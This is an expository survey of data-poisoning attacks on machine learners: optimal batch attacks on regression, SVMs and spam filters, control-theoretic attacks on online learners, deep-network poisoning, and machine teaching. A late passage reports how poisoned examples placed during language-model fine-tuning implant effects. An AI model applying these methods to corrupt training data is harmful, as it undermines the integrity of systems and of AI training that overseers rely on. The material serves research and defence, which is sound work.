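slope = Σ aᵢyᵢ, with aᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄) / Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²,

where x̄ is the average of the x values. Here the weights are −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the slope is −0.8. An attacker who wants a flat line and can alter only the y values needs changes δᵢ for which Σ aᵢδᵢ = 0.8.

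The smallest change depends on how the attacker measures effort. If effort is the sum of the squared changes, one large change counts for more than several small ones that add up to it, so the attacker spreads the change over all the points in proportion to their weights, adding 0.8x to each y. If effort is the sum of the absolute changes, a unit of change counts the same at every point, so the attacker puts the whole change on a point with the greatest weight. Raising the last y from 1 to 5 is enough, and so is lowering the first y by 4. An attacker who only wants to keep the largest single change small would move four of the points by 4/3 each.

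| What the attacker minimises | Changes to y | Squared effort | Absolute effort | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared changes | −1.6, −0.8, 0, 0.8, 1.6 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Largest single change | −1.33, −1.33, 0, 1.33, 1.33 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 1.33 |

All three attacks give a slope of exactly zero, but the second also raises the average of y from 2.4 to 3.2.

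Mei and Zhu tried the first two attacks on a record of how many days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen in each year from 1900 to 2000. Least squares gives a slope of −0.1, or one frozen day fewer per decade, and their fictitious attacker wants to hide this warming trend. (They derive the formulas for a positive slope that the attacker pushes down to zero, so the signs have to be reversed for the lake.)

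If the slope is exactly −0.1, the squared-effort attack changes each figure by a tenth of a day for every year between it and 1950, so the largest changes, at the two ends of the record, are five days. The absolute-effort attack changes only the figure for 2000, but raises it by about 172 days. Zhu plots the clean record on a scale from 40 to 140 days, so anyone who looked at the poisoned data would notice. This second attack is still smaller by the attacker's own measure, the sum of absolute changes, at 172 days compared with 255. That sum is therefore a poor guide to the risk of discovery if somebody plots the data.

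### Wines and spam

The other two experiments used the gradient method. In one, an SVM learned to tell good wines from bad, using 1,600 wines with 11 measured features each. The attacker wanted it to look as though only alcohol content mattered. To get a target model, Mei and Zhu relabelled the wines by alcohol content alone and trained a separate SVM. The attacker could change the features but not the labels.

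The optimal attack reduced the attacker risk to zero with an effort of 370. A naive attack, which moved every wine to the nearest point that the target model would classify correctly with a comfortable margin, took an effort of 515. The optimal attack mainly changed alcohol content, raising it for good wines and so strengthening its correlation with quality.

In the other experiment, Mei and Zhu trained a logistic regression spam filter on 4,601 emails, each described by the frequencies of 57 words and characters. The attacker wanted the filter to ignore the word "credit", which is a useful sign of spam. The obvious method is to delete the word from every email, and Mei and Zhu used the filter trained on those edited emails as the target model. Deleting the word took an effort of 390, while the optimal attack produced the same model with an effort of 232. The optimal attack lowered the frequency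 of "credit" in spam and raised it in legitimate email until the word no longer helped to tell them apart.

The optimal attacks therefore change the training data 28% and 41% less than the simple ones. The experiments show that the method works, but the simple attacks are weak baselines and both data sets are small. Mei and Zhu report a proof that the attacker's problem is convex in the SVM setting, so gradient steps lead to the true minimum. They give no such proof for logistic regression, so that attack may not be optimal. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) credit Mei and Zhu with introducing the target model into poisoning, but object that their gradient method can get stuck in bad local optima.

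### What if the assumptions fail?

Mei and Zhu assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm completely, which they call a strong assumption and a starting point. How much this assumption matters depends on the target. In the five-point example, an attacker who aims for a flat line doesn't need to know whether the operator uses least squares or ridge regression, because a penalty that shrinks the slope leaves a slope of zero unchanged. But if the operator uses the median of the slopes between all pairs of points, a standard method for data with outliers, both attacks weaken the trend without removing it. The slope is −0.875 on the clean data, −0.25 after the attack on a single point, and −0.075 after the attack that adds 0.8x to every y.

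The attacker also needs to be able to edit existing training data. In the spam experiment, it rewrote legitimate messages that other people had sent, which an outside spammer can't do. Suya and colleagues point out that changing or removing existing examples typically requires administrative access to the system, but adding examples doesn't.

Labels are another limit, since a label takes one of two values and has no derivative. *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) treats this case separately. The attacker can flip labels, with a penalty for each flip. The paper's medical data set has 699 labels, and there are about 7 × 10²¹ ways to choose ten of them, which is too many to try.

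They simplify the problem by scoring each flip separately. The gain from a flip is the amount by which it lowers the target model's own training loss, so the most useful labels to flip are those furthest from the target model's predictions. Finding the flips with the largest total gain within the attacker's budget is then the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard but has good approximate solutions. A greedy attacker always takes the flip with the highest gain per unit of cost. It is guaranteed at least 39% of the best possible total if it also compares its final selection with the best single flip and keeps the better of the two. Without that comparison, a cheap flip taken early could use up money needed for a much better one.

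Under this simplification, a low training loss makes the learner more likely to choose the target model, but as Mei and Zhu acknowledge, it doesn't guarantee that choice.

The same 39% guarantee holds for an attacker who adds examples from a fixed pool to the training set of a nearest-neighbour classifier. Each added example captures the inputs that lie closer to it than to any honest example, and the attacker wants to capture as many inputs as possible. This is hard because the added examples can capture some of the same inputs, and each input counts only once.

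### How many added examples are enough?

Suya and colleagues studied an attacker who can only add examples, but can give them any features and labels. At each step, the attacker trains a model on the current data, searches for the example on which this model's loss most exceeds the target model's, and adds it to the data. Each added example penalises the learner where it does worst relative to the target.

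Suya and colleagues prove that, for convex learners with suitable regularisation, the learned model converges to any target that some training set could produce. After T added examples, the largest gap in loss between the two models on any possible example is at most on the order of log T / T, so adding ten times as many examples shrinks this bound almost tenfold. The bound also increases with the difference between the target's loss on the clean data and that of the honestly trained model. An attacker therefore needs fewer examples to reach a target that fits the clean data nearly as well as the honest model than to reach one that contradicts the data. They also prove a lower bound on the number of examples that any attacker would need for a given target.

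An attacker can produce some target models only if the poisoned examples make up a large enough share of the data. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, derive this threshold from the same zero-gradient condition that Mei and Zhu use. The learner can settle on the target only if the gradients from all the training examples sum to zero there, so the gradients from the poisoned examples have to cancel those from the clean ones.

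In least squares regression, a single example can pull as hard as the attacker likes if its values are extreme enough. Any target is then reachable with any share of poison. In logistic regression the pull has a limit. Let t be the score that the target model gives an example, counted as positive if it agrees with the label. The example pulls the weights outward, towards larger values, with a strength of

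t / (1 + eᵗ),

which is never more than about 0.28. An example that the target gets wrong has a negative t and pulls inward, without any limit. Suppose the attacker wants a model that misclassifies every honest example with t = −1. Each honest example then pulls inward with a strength of 0.73, and the attacker needs at least 0.73/0.28, or about 2.6, poisoned examples for every honest one.

Few attackers could supply that much. But a target that misclassifies only 10% of the honest examples in this way and classifies the rest correctly with t = 2 is below the threshold. The honest data already pull outward on balance, so an attacker can reach this target with an arbitrarily small share of poison if features can take any value. The threshold helps explain why published attacks with different shares of poison seemed to give conflicting evidence about how vulnerable classifiers are.

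### Looking for the changes

Mei and Zhu explain why training a classifier to withstand altered inputs does not also protect it against altered training data. Robust learning, in their sense, prepares for future inputs that an attacker has moved by up to a certain distance, but it assumes that the training data is clean, which is no longer true after a training-set attack.

Suppose a spam filter should flag every message that scores 0.3 or higher, and the operator expects spammers to lower their scores by up to 0.05. A robust filter trained on clean data would set its threshold at 0.25. If an attacker has poisoned the data so that the threshold appears to be 0.6, the robust filter will use 0.55. It still allows for altered inputs, but it lets through all spam with scores between 0.3 and 0.55. Mei and Zhu add that the extra caution can make the model worse, since the learner protects itself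 against changes to data that an attacker has already changed.

Mei and Zhu propose that the defender also calculate the optimal attack and use it to decide which data human analysts should check. Against an attacker who minimises absolute changes to a regression line, analysts should look at the points at the far ends. In the other experiments, they should look for legitimate emails that mention "credit" unusually often and good wines with an implausible alcohol content. Mei and Zhu leave the design of a full defence to future work and report no test of how many attacks analysts would catch. The proposal also relies on the defender correctly guessing the attacker's goal and how the attacker measures effort. For example, analysts who check only the last years of the lake record would find a change of 172 days, but could easily miss changes of five days or less across the whole century.

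Zhu later suggested that defenders could solve the attacker's optimisation problem in reverse. The defender collects a few trusted items, examples whose labels an expert has verified at some expense. These are too few to train a model on, so the defender looks for the smallest set of label changes that would make the retrained model's predictions match the trusted labels, and passes the changed labels to experts as suspected errors. In Zhu's invented example, the Ministry of Magic has hired people for their magical heritage rather than their education, and a few trusted decisions are enough to point to the biased ones in its records.

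He leaves open when such a repair restores the original data. The five-point example shows that it need not. Suppose the attacker has raised the last y from 1 to 5, and the defender knows from another source that the slope should be −0.8. The repair with the smallest squared effort subtracts 0.8x from every y, which gives 5.6, 3.8, 3, 0.2 and 3.4. The slope is right again, but every value except the middle one is wrong, and the line is 0.8 too high. If the attacker had minimised squared effort as well, the same repair would have restored the data exactly. (Other defences remove suspicious examples before training, and some come with a certificate that limits the possible damage.)

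### Deep networks

The implicit function method assumes that the training objective has a single low point and that training reaches it. A deep network's objective has many low points, and the one that training reaches depends on the random starting weights and the order of the examples. The formula also requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, so a network with a million weights needs a matrix with 10¹² entries. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have used approximate versions on deep networks, but without any guarantee of correctness.

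The main alternative is to differentiate the training run. Training is a sequence of small updates, each with a derivative, so the chain rule gives the effect of any training example on the final model. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) dates the first such attack on neural networks to 2017 and lists MetaPoison as a later method that scales better.

For several years, attacks that aimed to lower a network's overall accuracy achieved little. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) introduced a method that generates thousands of poisoned examples in one pass. According to Lu and colleagues, adding 3% of poison this way lowered a small image network's accuracy on handwritten digits by 1.11 percentage points and a larger network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 images by 5.54 points. They call the effectiveness of such attacks "underwhelming".

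Bad models exist close to the original one, but the attacker struggles to find data that lead a learner to them. In the digit experiment, the poisoning changed the network's weights by 74% of their size, and accuracy fell only from 99.13% to 98.02%. When Lu and colleagues overwrote the weights directly, a well-chosen change of 50% brought accuracy down to 73.24%. Attackers with narrower goals, such as changing the label of one particular picture, face an easier problem.

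Engstrom and colleagues made much more progress by calculating the derivative through training exactly. The calculation runs backwards from the last update to the first and needs the network's state at every step. Storing all those states takes far too much memory for a large network, so their algorithm saves only some of them and recreates the others by repeating parts of the training. For a run of T updates, it keeps on the order of k·log_k T states, where k is a number the user chooses, and takes as much computing time as 1 + log_k T training runs. With 1,024 updates and k = 32, that is around 64 saved states and the computing time of three training runs.

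In ordinary training, exact derivatives change so abruptly from one data set to the next that they give no useful direction. Engstrom and colleagues therefore made the network respond more smoothly to the data, for example by averaging neighbouring values where the standard design takes the largest one. Their attack then altered the images and labels of 1,000 of the 40,000 training examples, or 2.5%, and lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 78%. Under the same rules, the strongest earlier attack, which first picks a bad target model and then looks for poisoned data that makes that model's gradient vanish, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

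An attacker can't normally make a victim use a smoother network. When Engstrom and colleagues added the same poisoned examples to the training set of a standard network, accuracy still fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. This is better evidence of a practical risk than the 78% figure, although the attacker still knew all the training data and nearly every detail of the training procedure. The method also doesn't prove that a smaller change would fail, so it doesn't determine the smallest sufficient change for a deep network.

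Two recent papers use poisoning as a test problem for faster bilevel optimisation. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) uses a version of the lake attack, in which the attacker shifts the responses in a regression within a fixed budget. With 100 training points, the poisoned models also did badly on test data that the attacker had not optimised against. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) applies a faster approximation of the implicit function formula to poisoning. The models it poisons are still small: logistic regression and a simple neural network for handwritten digits, and a network with two convolutional layers for CIFAR-10.

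## How does an attacker steer a learner that updates after every example?

The attacks in the previous section alter a complete training set before the learner trains on it. Attackers of an online learner can watch how the model responds to each example before they choose the next, but they must decide about each one before the later data exist. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2020) gives the example of online shops, where customers keep producing data and the learner usually updates daily.

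### Training as a control problem

Optimal control is the branch of mathematics that deals with steering a changing system, such as a rocket, at the lowest cost. Zhu proposed treating the learner as the system. Its state is the current model w(t), the control input u(t) is the next training example, and the dynamics are the learner's update rule,

w(t+1) = f(w(t), u(t)),

for example one step of gradient descent. The attacker chooses the inputs that minimise

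g_T(w(T)) + Σ g_t(w(t), u(t)),

where the sum runs over the steps from 0 to T − 1. The running cost g_t is usually the perturbation cost of the example at step t. The terminal cost g_T measures how far the final model falls short of the attacker's goal, for example its distance from a target model. If the running cost is simply 1 per example, the attacker looks for the shortest sequence that does the job.

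Batch poisoning is the case T = 1, where the only control input is the whole training set, the dynamics are the training algorithm, and the two costs are Mei and Zhu's attacker effort and attacker risk. Zhu calls this a degenerate control problem and warns that control theorists have paid little attention to one-step problems, so there may be few methods to borrow. Evasion is also a control problem, in which the state is the message itself, the attacker's action changes it, and the classifier appears only in the terminal cost.

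Attacking an online learner is a standard control problem with many steps. The solution can be a fixed sequence of examples or a policy, which is a function that gives the next action for any state the attacker observes. The problem is still not easy because, as Zhu points out, a learner's dynamics are usually complex and highly nonlinear. He also notes that the formula assumes the costs of separate actions add up. That assumption would be wrong for an operator who ignores ten strange messages but investigates after the eleventh.

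### Why it pays to spend early

A learner that tracks the average of a single number shows what planning adds. After each example a, it updates its estimate θ by the rule

θ ← θ + 0.1(a − θ).

The estimate starts at 0, all honest examples are 0, and the attacker wants θ = 1. If the attacker replaces every example with 1, each update closes a tenth of the remaining gap. The estimate is 0.65 after ten examples and 0.69 after eleven, and it never reaches 1. If the attacker sends 1.5 instead, the estimate is 0.98 after ten examples and 1.03 after eleven. The attacker then sends 1s, and the estimate falls back toward 1.

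Suppose the attacker's penalty grows by a² when it changes an example from 0 to a, and by ten times the squared distance between θ and 1 after each update. The table compares several strategies over the first 100 examples.

| Strategy | First three examples | Where θ settles | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Greedy | 0.91, 0.83, 0.77 | 0.50 | 305 |
| Always 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 143 |
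| 1.5 eleven times, then 1 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1 | 135 |
| Best long-run plan | 2.67, 2.15, 1.79 | 0.91 | 120 |

A greedy attacker minimises the cost of the current example and ignores later ones, so it stalls halfway to the target, at θ = 0.5. Sending 0.6 instead of 0.5 at that point would cost an extra 0.11 and reduce that step's distance cost by only 0.10. The attacker therefore keeps sending 0.5, even though the change would also bring θ closer to the target for many later examples. Its cost stays at 2.75 per example, while holding θ at 1 would cost only 1.

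The best plan has a higher cost than the greedy attack on the first example, 12.5 compared with 9.1, but it soon reaches a state it can maintain at low cost. It settles slightly below the target because closing the remaining gap would add more cost than it saves.

The attacker can plan a few examples ahead, send the first one, and plan again, instead of planning the whole stream at once. The greedy attack looks only one example ahead. If the attacker looks two examples ahead, θ settles at 0.66. With five it settles at 0.83, and with ten at 0.90, almost the 0.91 of the best plan. A slower learner requires a longer look-ahead. If the update moved θ by 0.01(a − θ), each change would take about ten times as long to benefit the attacker.

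### An attacker who knows the whole stream

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied an attacker who knows every example in the stream, their order, the learning algorithm, its settings and any defences. The attacker may change at most K of the T examples. The learner is a linear classifier that updates by online gradient descent. It forces every feature into the range from −1 to 1, so a few extreme examples cannot ruin it.

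Wang and Chaudhuri distinguish two goals for the attacker. In the semi-online setting, only the final model w(T) matters, as when a company trains a classifier on a stream of data before deploying it. The attacker maximises f(w(T)), where f could be the model's error rate. In the fully online setting, the model is used while it learns, as with a tool that predicts share prices. The attacker then maximises the sum of f(w(t)) over all steps, where w(t) is the model at step t.

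An error rate counts mistakes, so it has no useful gradient. Wang and Chaudhuri replace it with the logistic loss on a separate set of validation examples. Maximising this loss directly can leave the attacker stuck at a classifier that gives every input the same label, so they reverse the validation labels and look for poisoned data that makes the model fit the reversed labels well.

The attacker also needs to know how a change to an early example affects the final model. Mei and Zhu's KKT method does not work here, because an online learner's current model is not the minimum of a training objective. Wang and Chaudhuri use the chain rule instead. If F is the smoothed goal and x(i) is the example at step i, then

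∂F/∂x(i) = ∂F/∂w(T) · ∂w(T)/∂w(T−1) ⋯ ∂w(i+2)/∂w(i+1) · ∂w(i+1)/∂x(i).

The last factor is the direct effect of the example on the next model, and the factors before it carry this effect through the later updates. In the averaging case, the direct effect is 0.1 and every later update multiplies it by 0.9. Changing an example by one unit therefore moves the final estimate by 0.1 × 0.9^k, where k is the number of examples that follow it.

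Most of these products share the same factors, so the attacker calculates them in one pass backward through the stream. The computing time grows with Td², where d is the number of features. For 400 examples with 50 features, this is on the order of a million operations.

Control theorists use the same backward calculation in Pontryagin's principle, a set of conditions that every optimal sequence of actions must meet. The principle can also be used to improve a model's training. *Data Selection via Optimal Control for Language Models* (2024) uses it to choose good training data, and *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) uses it to plan training to minimize the final error.

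The attacker must then decide which examples to change. There are about 2 × 10⁵⁵ ways to choose 40 examples out of 400, so Wang and Chaudhuri propose three shortcuts. The Incremental Attack repeatedly takes the example with the largest gradient and changes it a little, until it has altered K different examples or stops making progress. The Interval Attack tries blocks of K consecutive examples and keeps the best one. The Teach-and-Reinforce Attack makes some of its changes to the first examples and spreads the others evenly over the rest of the stream. The attacker tries several ways of dividing the changes between these two parts.

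Wang and Chaudhuri tested the attacks on streams of 400 examples from four data sets: artificial points in two dimensions, handwritten ones and sevens, pictures of sandals and boots, and emails from Spambase. The learner started from a classifier already trained on other data, and without an attack it was more than 90% accurate. They compared their attacks with one that ignored the order of the data and one that only flipped labels.

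The Incremental and Interval Attacks were generally the most effective against the final model, and Teach-and-Reinforce was the most effective against all the intermediate models. On every data set except the artificial one, the planned attacks were highly effective and did more damage than the two simpler ones. The table shows where the Incremental and Interval Attacks concentrated their changes.

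| Learner's step size | Only the final model matters | All models matter |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or slowly shrinking | End of the stream | Start, except that the Incremental Attack spread its changes on the picture data |
| Quickly shrinking | Start | Start |

The averaging example explains much of this pattern. With a constant step size, changing the last example moves the final estimate about ten times as far as making the same change 22 examples earlier. If all the estimates count, an early change has more effect because it alters every later estimate. Over a long stream, the effects of an early one-unit change add up to almost 1, compared with 0.1 for the same change to the last example. When the step size shrinks quickly, early examples matter most for either goal. In Wang and Chaudhuri's version of this schedule, the step size is inversely proportional to the number of examples seen,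 so the first step is 400 times as large as the last.

The attacks did the most damage to learners whose step sizes shrank quickly, and the final model was easier to corrupt than the whole series of models. Wang and Chaudhuri suspect that both results occur because the model depends heavily on a few examples. Their experiments cover only linear classifiers on short streams.

When the attacker knows the whole stream, the online problem effectively becomes an offline one, according to *Attacks on online learners*, which describes this setting as idealised. The order of the data still matters, but the attacker can revise earlier changes in light of later ones.

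Researchers have since applied the chain-rule method to much larger models. Engstrom and colleagues used it to calculate derivatives through the training of a neural network. They reshuffled the training set for each new version of the poisoned data, so unlike Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker, they could not rely on any particular order.

### Planning without knowing the future

The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' paper sits between the source of the data and the learner. At each step, the attacker sees the current model θ and the next honest example z, and decides whether to pass it on or replace it with an altered example a. They cannot go back to earlier examples, and they know neither the future ones nor the distribution they come from. There is no limit on how many examples they may change, but every change has a price. The running cost is

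g = (perturbation cost of changing z to a) + λ · (distance from the attacker's goal),

where λ sets how much the attacker cares about the goal. The attacker minimises the expected sum of all future running costs, with the cost t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.99, a cost 100 examples ahead counts for 37% of an immediate one.

Zhang and colleagues treat this as a Markov decision process, a decision problem in which the next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action. The state is the current model and the incoming example. Once the attacker chooses the action a, the update rule determines the next model exactly, so only the next honest example is random.

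An attacker who knew the distribution of the examples could solve this problem directly. Zhang and colleagues' attacker doesn't know the distribution, so it uses the examples seen so far as an estimate. It then applies model predictive control, in which it plans ahead, takes only the first step of the plan, and plans again when new information arrives.

One version of the attack, called NLP (for nonlinear programming), guesses the next h examples by drawing them at random from past data. It calculates the best changes to all of them together, makes the first change, and repeats the calculation when the next example arrives. The other version trains a policy with a reinforcement learning method called DDPG. One neural network proposes an altered example, and another estimates how well using it would serve the attacker's objective in the long run. In the experiments, the attacker trained the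 policy once, on data collected before the attack, and then used it without further training. This takes much less computation during the attack than solving a new optimisation problem at every step.

In the first test, half the data came from a bell curve centred at −1 and half from one centred at +1. The learner was an online version of soft k-means, which places a centre in each group of data and moves both centres slightly after every example, moving the nearer one further. The centres started at −2 and +2 and would normally have moved inward to −1 and +1. The attacker wanted to move them outward to −3 and +3. The table gives the total discounted cost over 500 examples, where lower is better for the attacker.

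| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| None | 3,643 |
| Greedy | 3,372 |
| Learned policy (DDPG) | 1,267 |
| Planner (NLP) | 1,265 |
| Attacker who knows all future examples | 1,256 |

The greedy attack reduced the cost by 7%, and the planned attacks reduced it by 65%. The planners made large changes at first to move the centres quickly to their targets, then smaller ones to keep them there. The greedy attacker changed every example slightly and never moved the centres far. The learner moved its centres by at most 1% of the distance to each new example, and Zhang and colleagues set λ to 10. By a rough calculation, a greedy attacker at these values shifts an example by only about a tenth of the distance between the nearer centre and its target, but holding a centre at +3 when the honest data lie around +1 requires shifts of about 2.

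Knowing the future examples gained the attacker less than 1% in this test. The honest examples were drawn independently from a source that never changed, so a random sample of past data was a good substitute for future data. The learner's small steps also averaged out differences between samples. If the data drifted over time, past examples would be a worse guide, and knowing the future ones would probably help more.

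The planner looked 100 examples ahead (the paper's chart is labeled 80). That is much further than the averaging example needed, but the k-means learner's steps were also ten times smaller. Looking further ahead means the attacker has to solve a larger problem at every step.

Zhang and colleagues then ran ten tests on real data, five against k-means and five against online logistic regression. The logistic regression tests used data on banknotes, breast cancer samples, fetal heart recordings, sonar signals and handwritten digits. The k-means tests used the same breast cancer and digit data, plus data on students' knowledge, wheat seeds and body posture. They reduced the larger data sets to 30 features and ran each attack for 300 examples. They chose both the learner's starting model and the attacker's target at random. A real attacker would have a more specific target, but random targets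 make it less likely that the method worked only because the targets were convenient.

The paper reports that the planned attacks were close to optimal on the real data too. In the logistic regression tests, the attacker needs some look-ahead because the paper's running cost measures the distance from the goal before the learner has processed the current example. Changing that example therefore brings no immediate benefit, and a greedy attacker would leave it alone.

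### What does it cost not to know the data?

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the attacker loses by planning with an estimated distribution. Let ε be the total difference between the estimated and true probabilities, which ranges from 0 for a perfect estimate to 2 for a completely wrong one. If C is the highest possible running cost of a single step, the attacker's expected total cost exceeds the optimum by at most

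γCε / (1 − γ)².

This gap, called the attacker's regret, shrinks in proportion as the error in the estimate falls. If the honest examples come from a finite collection, the bound on the regret is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples the attacker has seen, so four times as much data halves it. If the features can take any value, the estimate improves more slowly, especially when there are many features.

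The theorem guarantees little in practice. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 9,900·C·ε, but the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100·C, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.01. If each example is drawn uniformly from a collection of 1,000, an attacker would need to see about six million examples to estimate the distribution that precisely. Yet in the clustering test, with a stream of just 500 examples, the planners came within 1% of the attacker who knew the future. The theorem allows for the worst possible learner and cost function, but in practice many errors in the estimate hardly change the best action.

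Wang and Chaudhuri, like Zhang and colleagues, make the strong assumption that the attacker knows the exact update rule and the model's parameters and can rewrite honest people's data. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) points out that when a cloud service updates its model during use, an outsider normally cannot see the current weights. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025) argues that real attackers on bandits (programs that learn by trial which option gives the best reward) can add false data more easily than alter genuine data.

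### Later work on sequential attacks

Some attackers use the early part of the stream to prepare a later attack, hiding the effect until the end. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021), the attacker first sends a sequence of inconspicuous examples that make the model more sensitive to one particular batch of data. When the attacker sends that batch, a single update ruins the model before anyone monitoring it can step in.

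Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, also treat poisoning as a Markov decision process, mainly to calculate how much damage a learner could suffer. Their attacker observes the learner's entire history and adapts to it, but controls each example only with a fixed probability. It must choose examples from a permitted set, such as those an outlier detector would pass, rather than being penalised for changes. Its goal is to maximise the average harm over an unlimited time. Early setbacks average out to nothing over that time, so what matters is the state in which the attacker can keep the learner.

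One of Bose and colleagues' two test problems is to estimate an average. The learner uses the same rule as in the worked example, with optional noise as a defence. They distinguish their dynamic attacker from a static one, who corrupts part of the data before learning starts and cannot react afterwards. They cite Wang and Chaudhuri, and Zhang and colleagues, as evidence that dynamic attacks can be more powerful.

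Other learners update after each batch of data, called a task. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) studies learners that minimise the loss on the newest task plus a penalty for moving away from the previous model. The averaging learner is a simple case. If the loss is ½(θ − a)² and the penalty is 4.5 times the squared distance from the old estimate, the new estimate is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times a, as before.

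Hu and Duan's attacker knows the current model and data and has a limited budget for changing each task they attack. The attacker can shift the data in one direction or add noise that averages to zero. For noise, Hu and Duan derive an approximate best strategy of concentrating the budget on the combination of features and labels that the model reacts to most strongly.

The paper also shows that, in some problems, this kind of learner may never converge to the right answer if the attacker poisons a constant share of all tasks and either shifts the data or adds noise whose permitted size grows with the number of tasks. A persistent shift is especially hard to counter because the learner cannot distinguish it from a real change in the data. The theorem proves only that such problems exist, and it covers only defences that adjust the penalty, so the abstract's claim that no defence succeeds is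 broader than the result.

The order of the data also matters when developers fine-tune a language model, or train it further on a smaller set of examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that poisoned examples worked best when spread evenly through fine-tuning. Roughly 100 or more poisoned examples at the end also worked, but poison at the beginning was mostly ineffective. Later training on clean data reduced the attack's success almost to zero. This resembles Wang and Chaudhuri's result for learners with constant steps when only the final model matters. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that dividing a fixed amount of poison between two training stages could do more harm than putting it all into one.

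Little research has been done on planned attacks on data streams. The 2025 survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* still lists online and accumulative poisoning as topics for future research. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested five streaming learners for networks of connected devices, but only against flipped labels and added noise. Label flipping was weaker than the best planned attack in Wang and Chaudhuri's experiments, so such tests probably underestimate what an attacker who plans ahead could do.

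## How much must the attacker know about the learner it steers?

An attacker who can't see a learner's update rule or current model may still be able to probe the learner to find out what to teach it next. The two main papers on combining probing with teaching come from machine teaching, and both study a teacher who wants the learner to get the right answers.

### Teaching by quiz

In *Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019), the teacher has a finite set X of inputs and the correct label of each. The learner has a set H of candidate decision functions, one of which labels every input correctly. After each lesson, the learner may adopt any candidate that agrees with all the examples it has seen. The teacher knows an upper limit on the size of H, but not which functions it contains or how the learner chooses among them.

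A teacher who gets no feedback from the learner may have to label every input. Suppose the inputs are (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 3), (2, 3, 1) and their negatives, and the correct rule accepts the three positive ones. The learner puts a threshold on one of the three features. If the teacher knows that the learner uses the second feature, the examples (2, 1, 3) and (−2, −1, −3) are enough, because they lie closest to zero on that feature. If the teacher doesn't know which feature the learner uses, all six examples are needed. Without (2, 1, 3), for example, a learner that uses the second feature sees only the values 2 and 3 among accepted inputs, so it may set its threshold at 1.5 and reject (2, 1, 3). With 1,000 features, the same construction requires 2,000 examples instead of two.

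Quizzing the learner avoids most of this. The teacher's algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every input a weight of 1/|X|, where |X| is the number of inputs, and draw a random threshold for each.
2. Test the learner's current classifier on every input and list its mistakes. If there are none, stop.
3. If the mistakes have a combined weight below 1, double the weight of each one, and repeat until the combined weight is at least 1. Whenever an input's weight passes its threshold for the first time, show the learner that input with its correct label.
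4. Let the learner choose a new classifier and return to step 2.

Inputs that the learner repeatedly gets wrong gain a large weight, so the teacher is likely to pick them. The thresholds come from an exponential distribution with an average of 1/ln(|H|/δ), where |H| is the number of candidates and δ is the teacher's accepted risk of failure, so most thresholds are far below 1. Once the inputs that a given wrong candidate mislabels have a total weight of 1, the chance that the teacher has shown none of them is at most δ/|H|.

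To see why this takes few examples, let t be the number that a teacher who knew H would need. Every wrong candidate must mislabel at least one of those t examples, because otherwise the learner could still hold it after seeing them all. Each doubling in step 3 therefore doubles the weight of at least one of them. A weight starts at 1/|X| and never exceeds 2, so it can double at most log₂(2|X|) times, and the teacher makes at most t·log₂(2|X|) doublings altogether. Each doubling adds at most 1 to the total weight, and the expected number of examples is at most proportional to that total. This gives an upper limit of

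(1 + t·log₂(2|X|)) · ln(|H|/δ)

examples on average, which Dasgupta and colleagues write as O(t · log|X| · log|H|).

For a threshold on a single score, t is 2. With 1,000 possible scores there are 1,001 candidates, and for δ = 5% the limit is about 227 examples. With a million scores it is about 721. Both limits are much higher than two, but far lower than the number of examples that labelling everything would require.

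Quizzing the learner takes the most work because the teacher tests every input in every round. That means up to 22,000 probes over 22 rounds for 1,000 scores, and up to 42 million probes for a million scores. Binary search finds a threshold among 1,000 scores with ten queries, but only someone who knows there is a threshold can use it. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that a teacher without this knowledge must either test or label every input, since the learner might be considering a rule that is wrong on only one of them.

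The teacher needs far fewer probes if the learner also reports whether its remaining candidates disagree about an input. The teacher can then go through the inputs once in random order and label only those on which the candidates disagree. For 1,000 scores, this takes 1,000 probes, and the theorem's limit is about 193 examples. If the correct threshold is in the middle, the average is only about 14 examples, so these limits can be very pessimistic.

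The quiz algorithm also did well in experiments. The teacher chose 19 examples in five batches from an artificial set of 4,000 points in two crescent shapes, and 4,445 examples from a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. It stopped as soon as the learner's accuracy was within 0.01 of what it reached on the full data, so the learner's final classifier may have differed from the one trained on the full data.

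### When the teacher and the learner describe the data differently

*Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017) studies an online learner whose features differ from the teacher's. The teacher doesn't know how the features correspond and can't see the learner's weights w. But it knows the learner's loss and update rule, so the learner is less of a black box than in the quiz algorithm.

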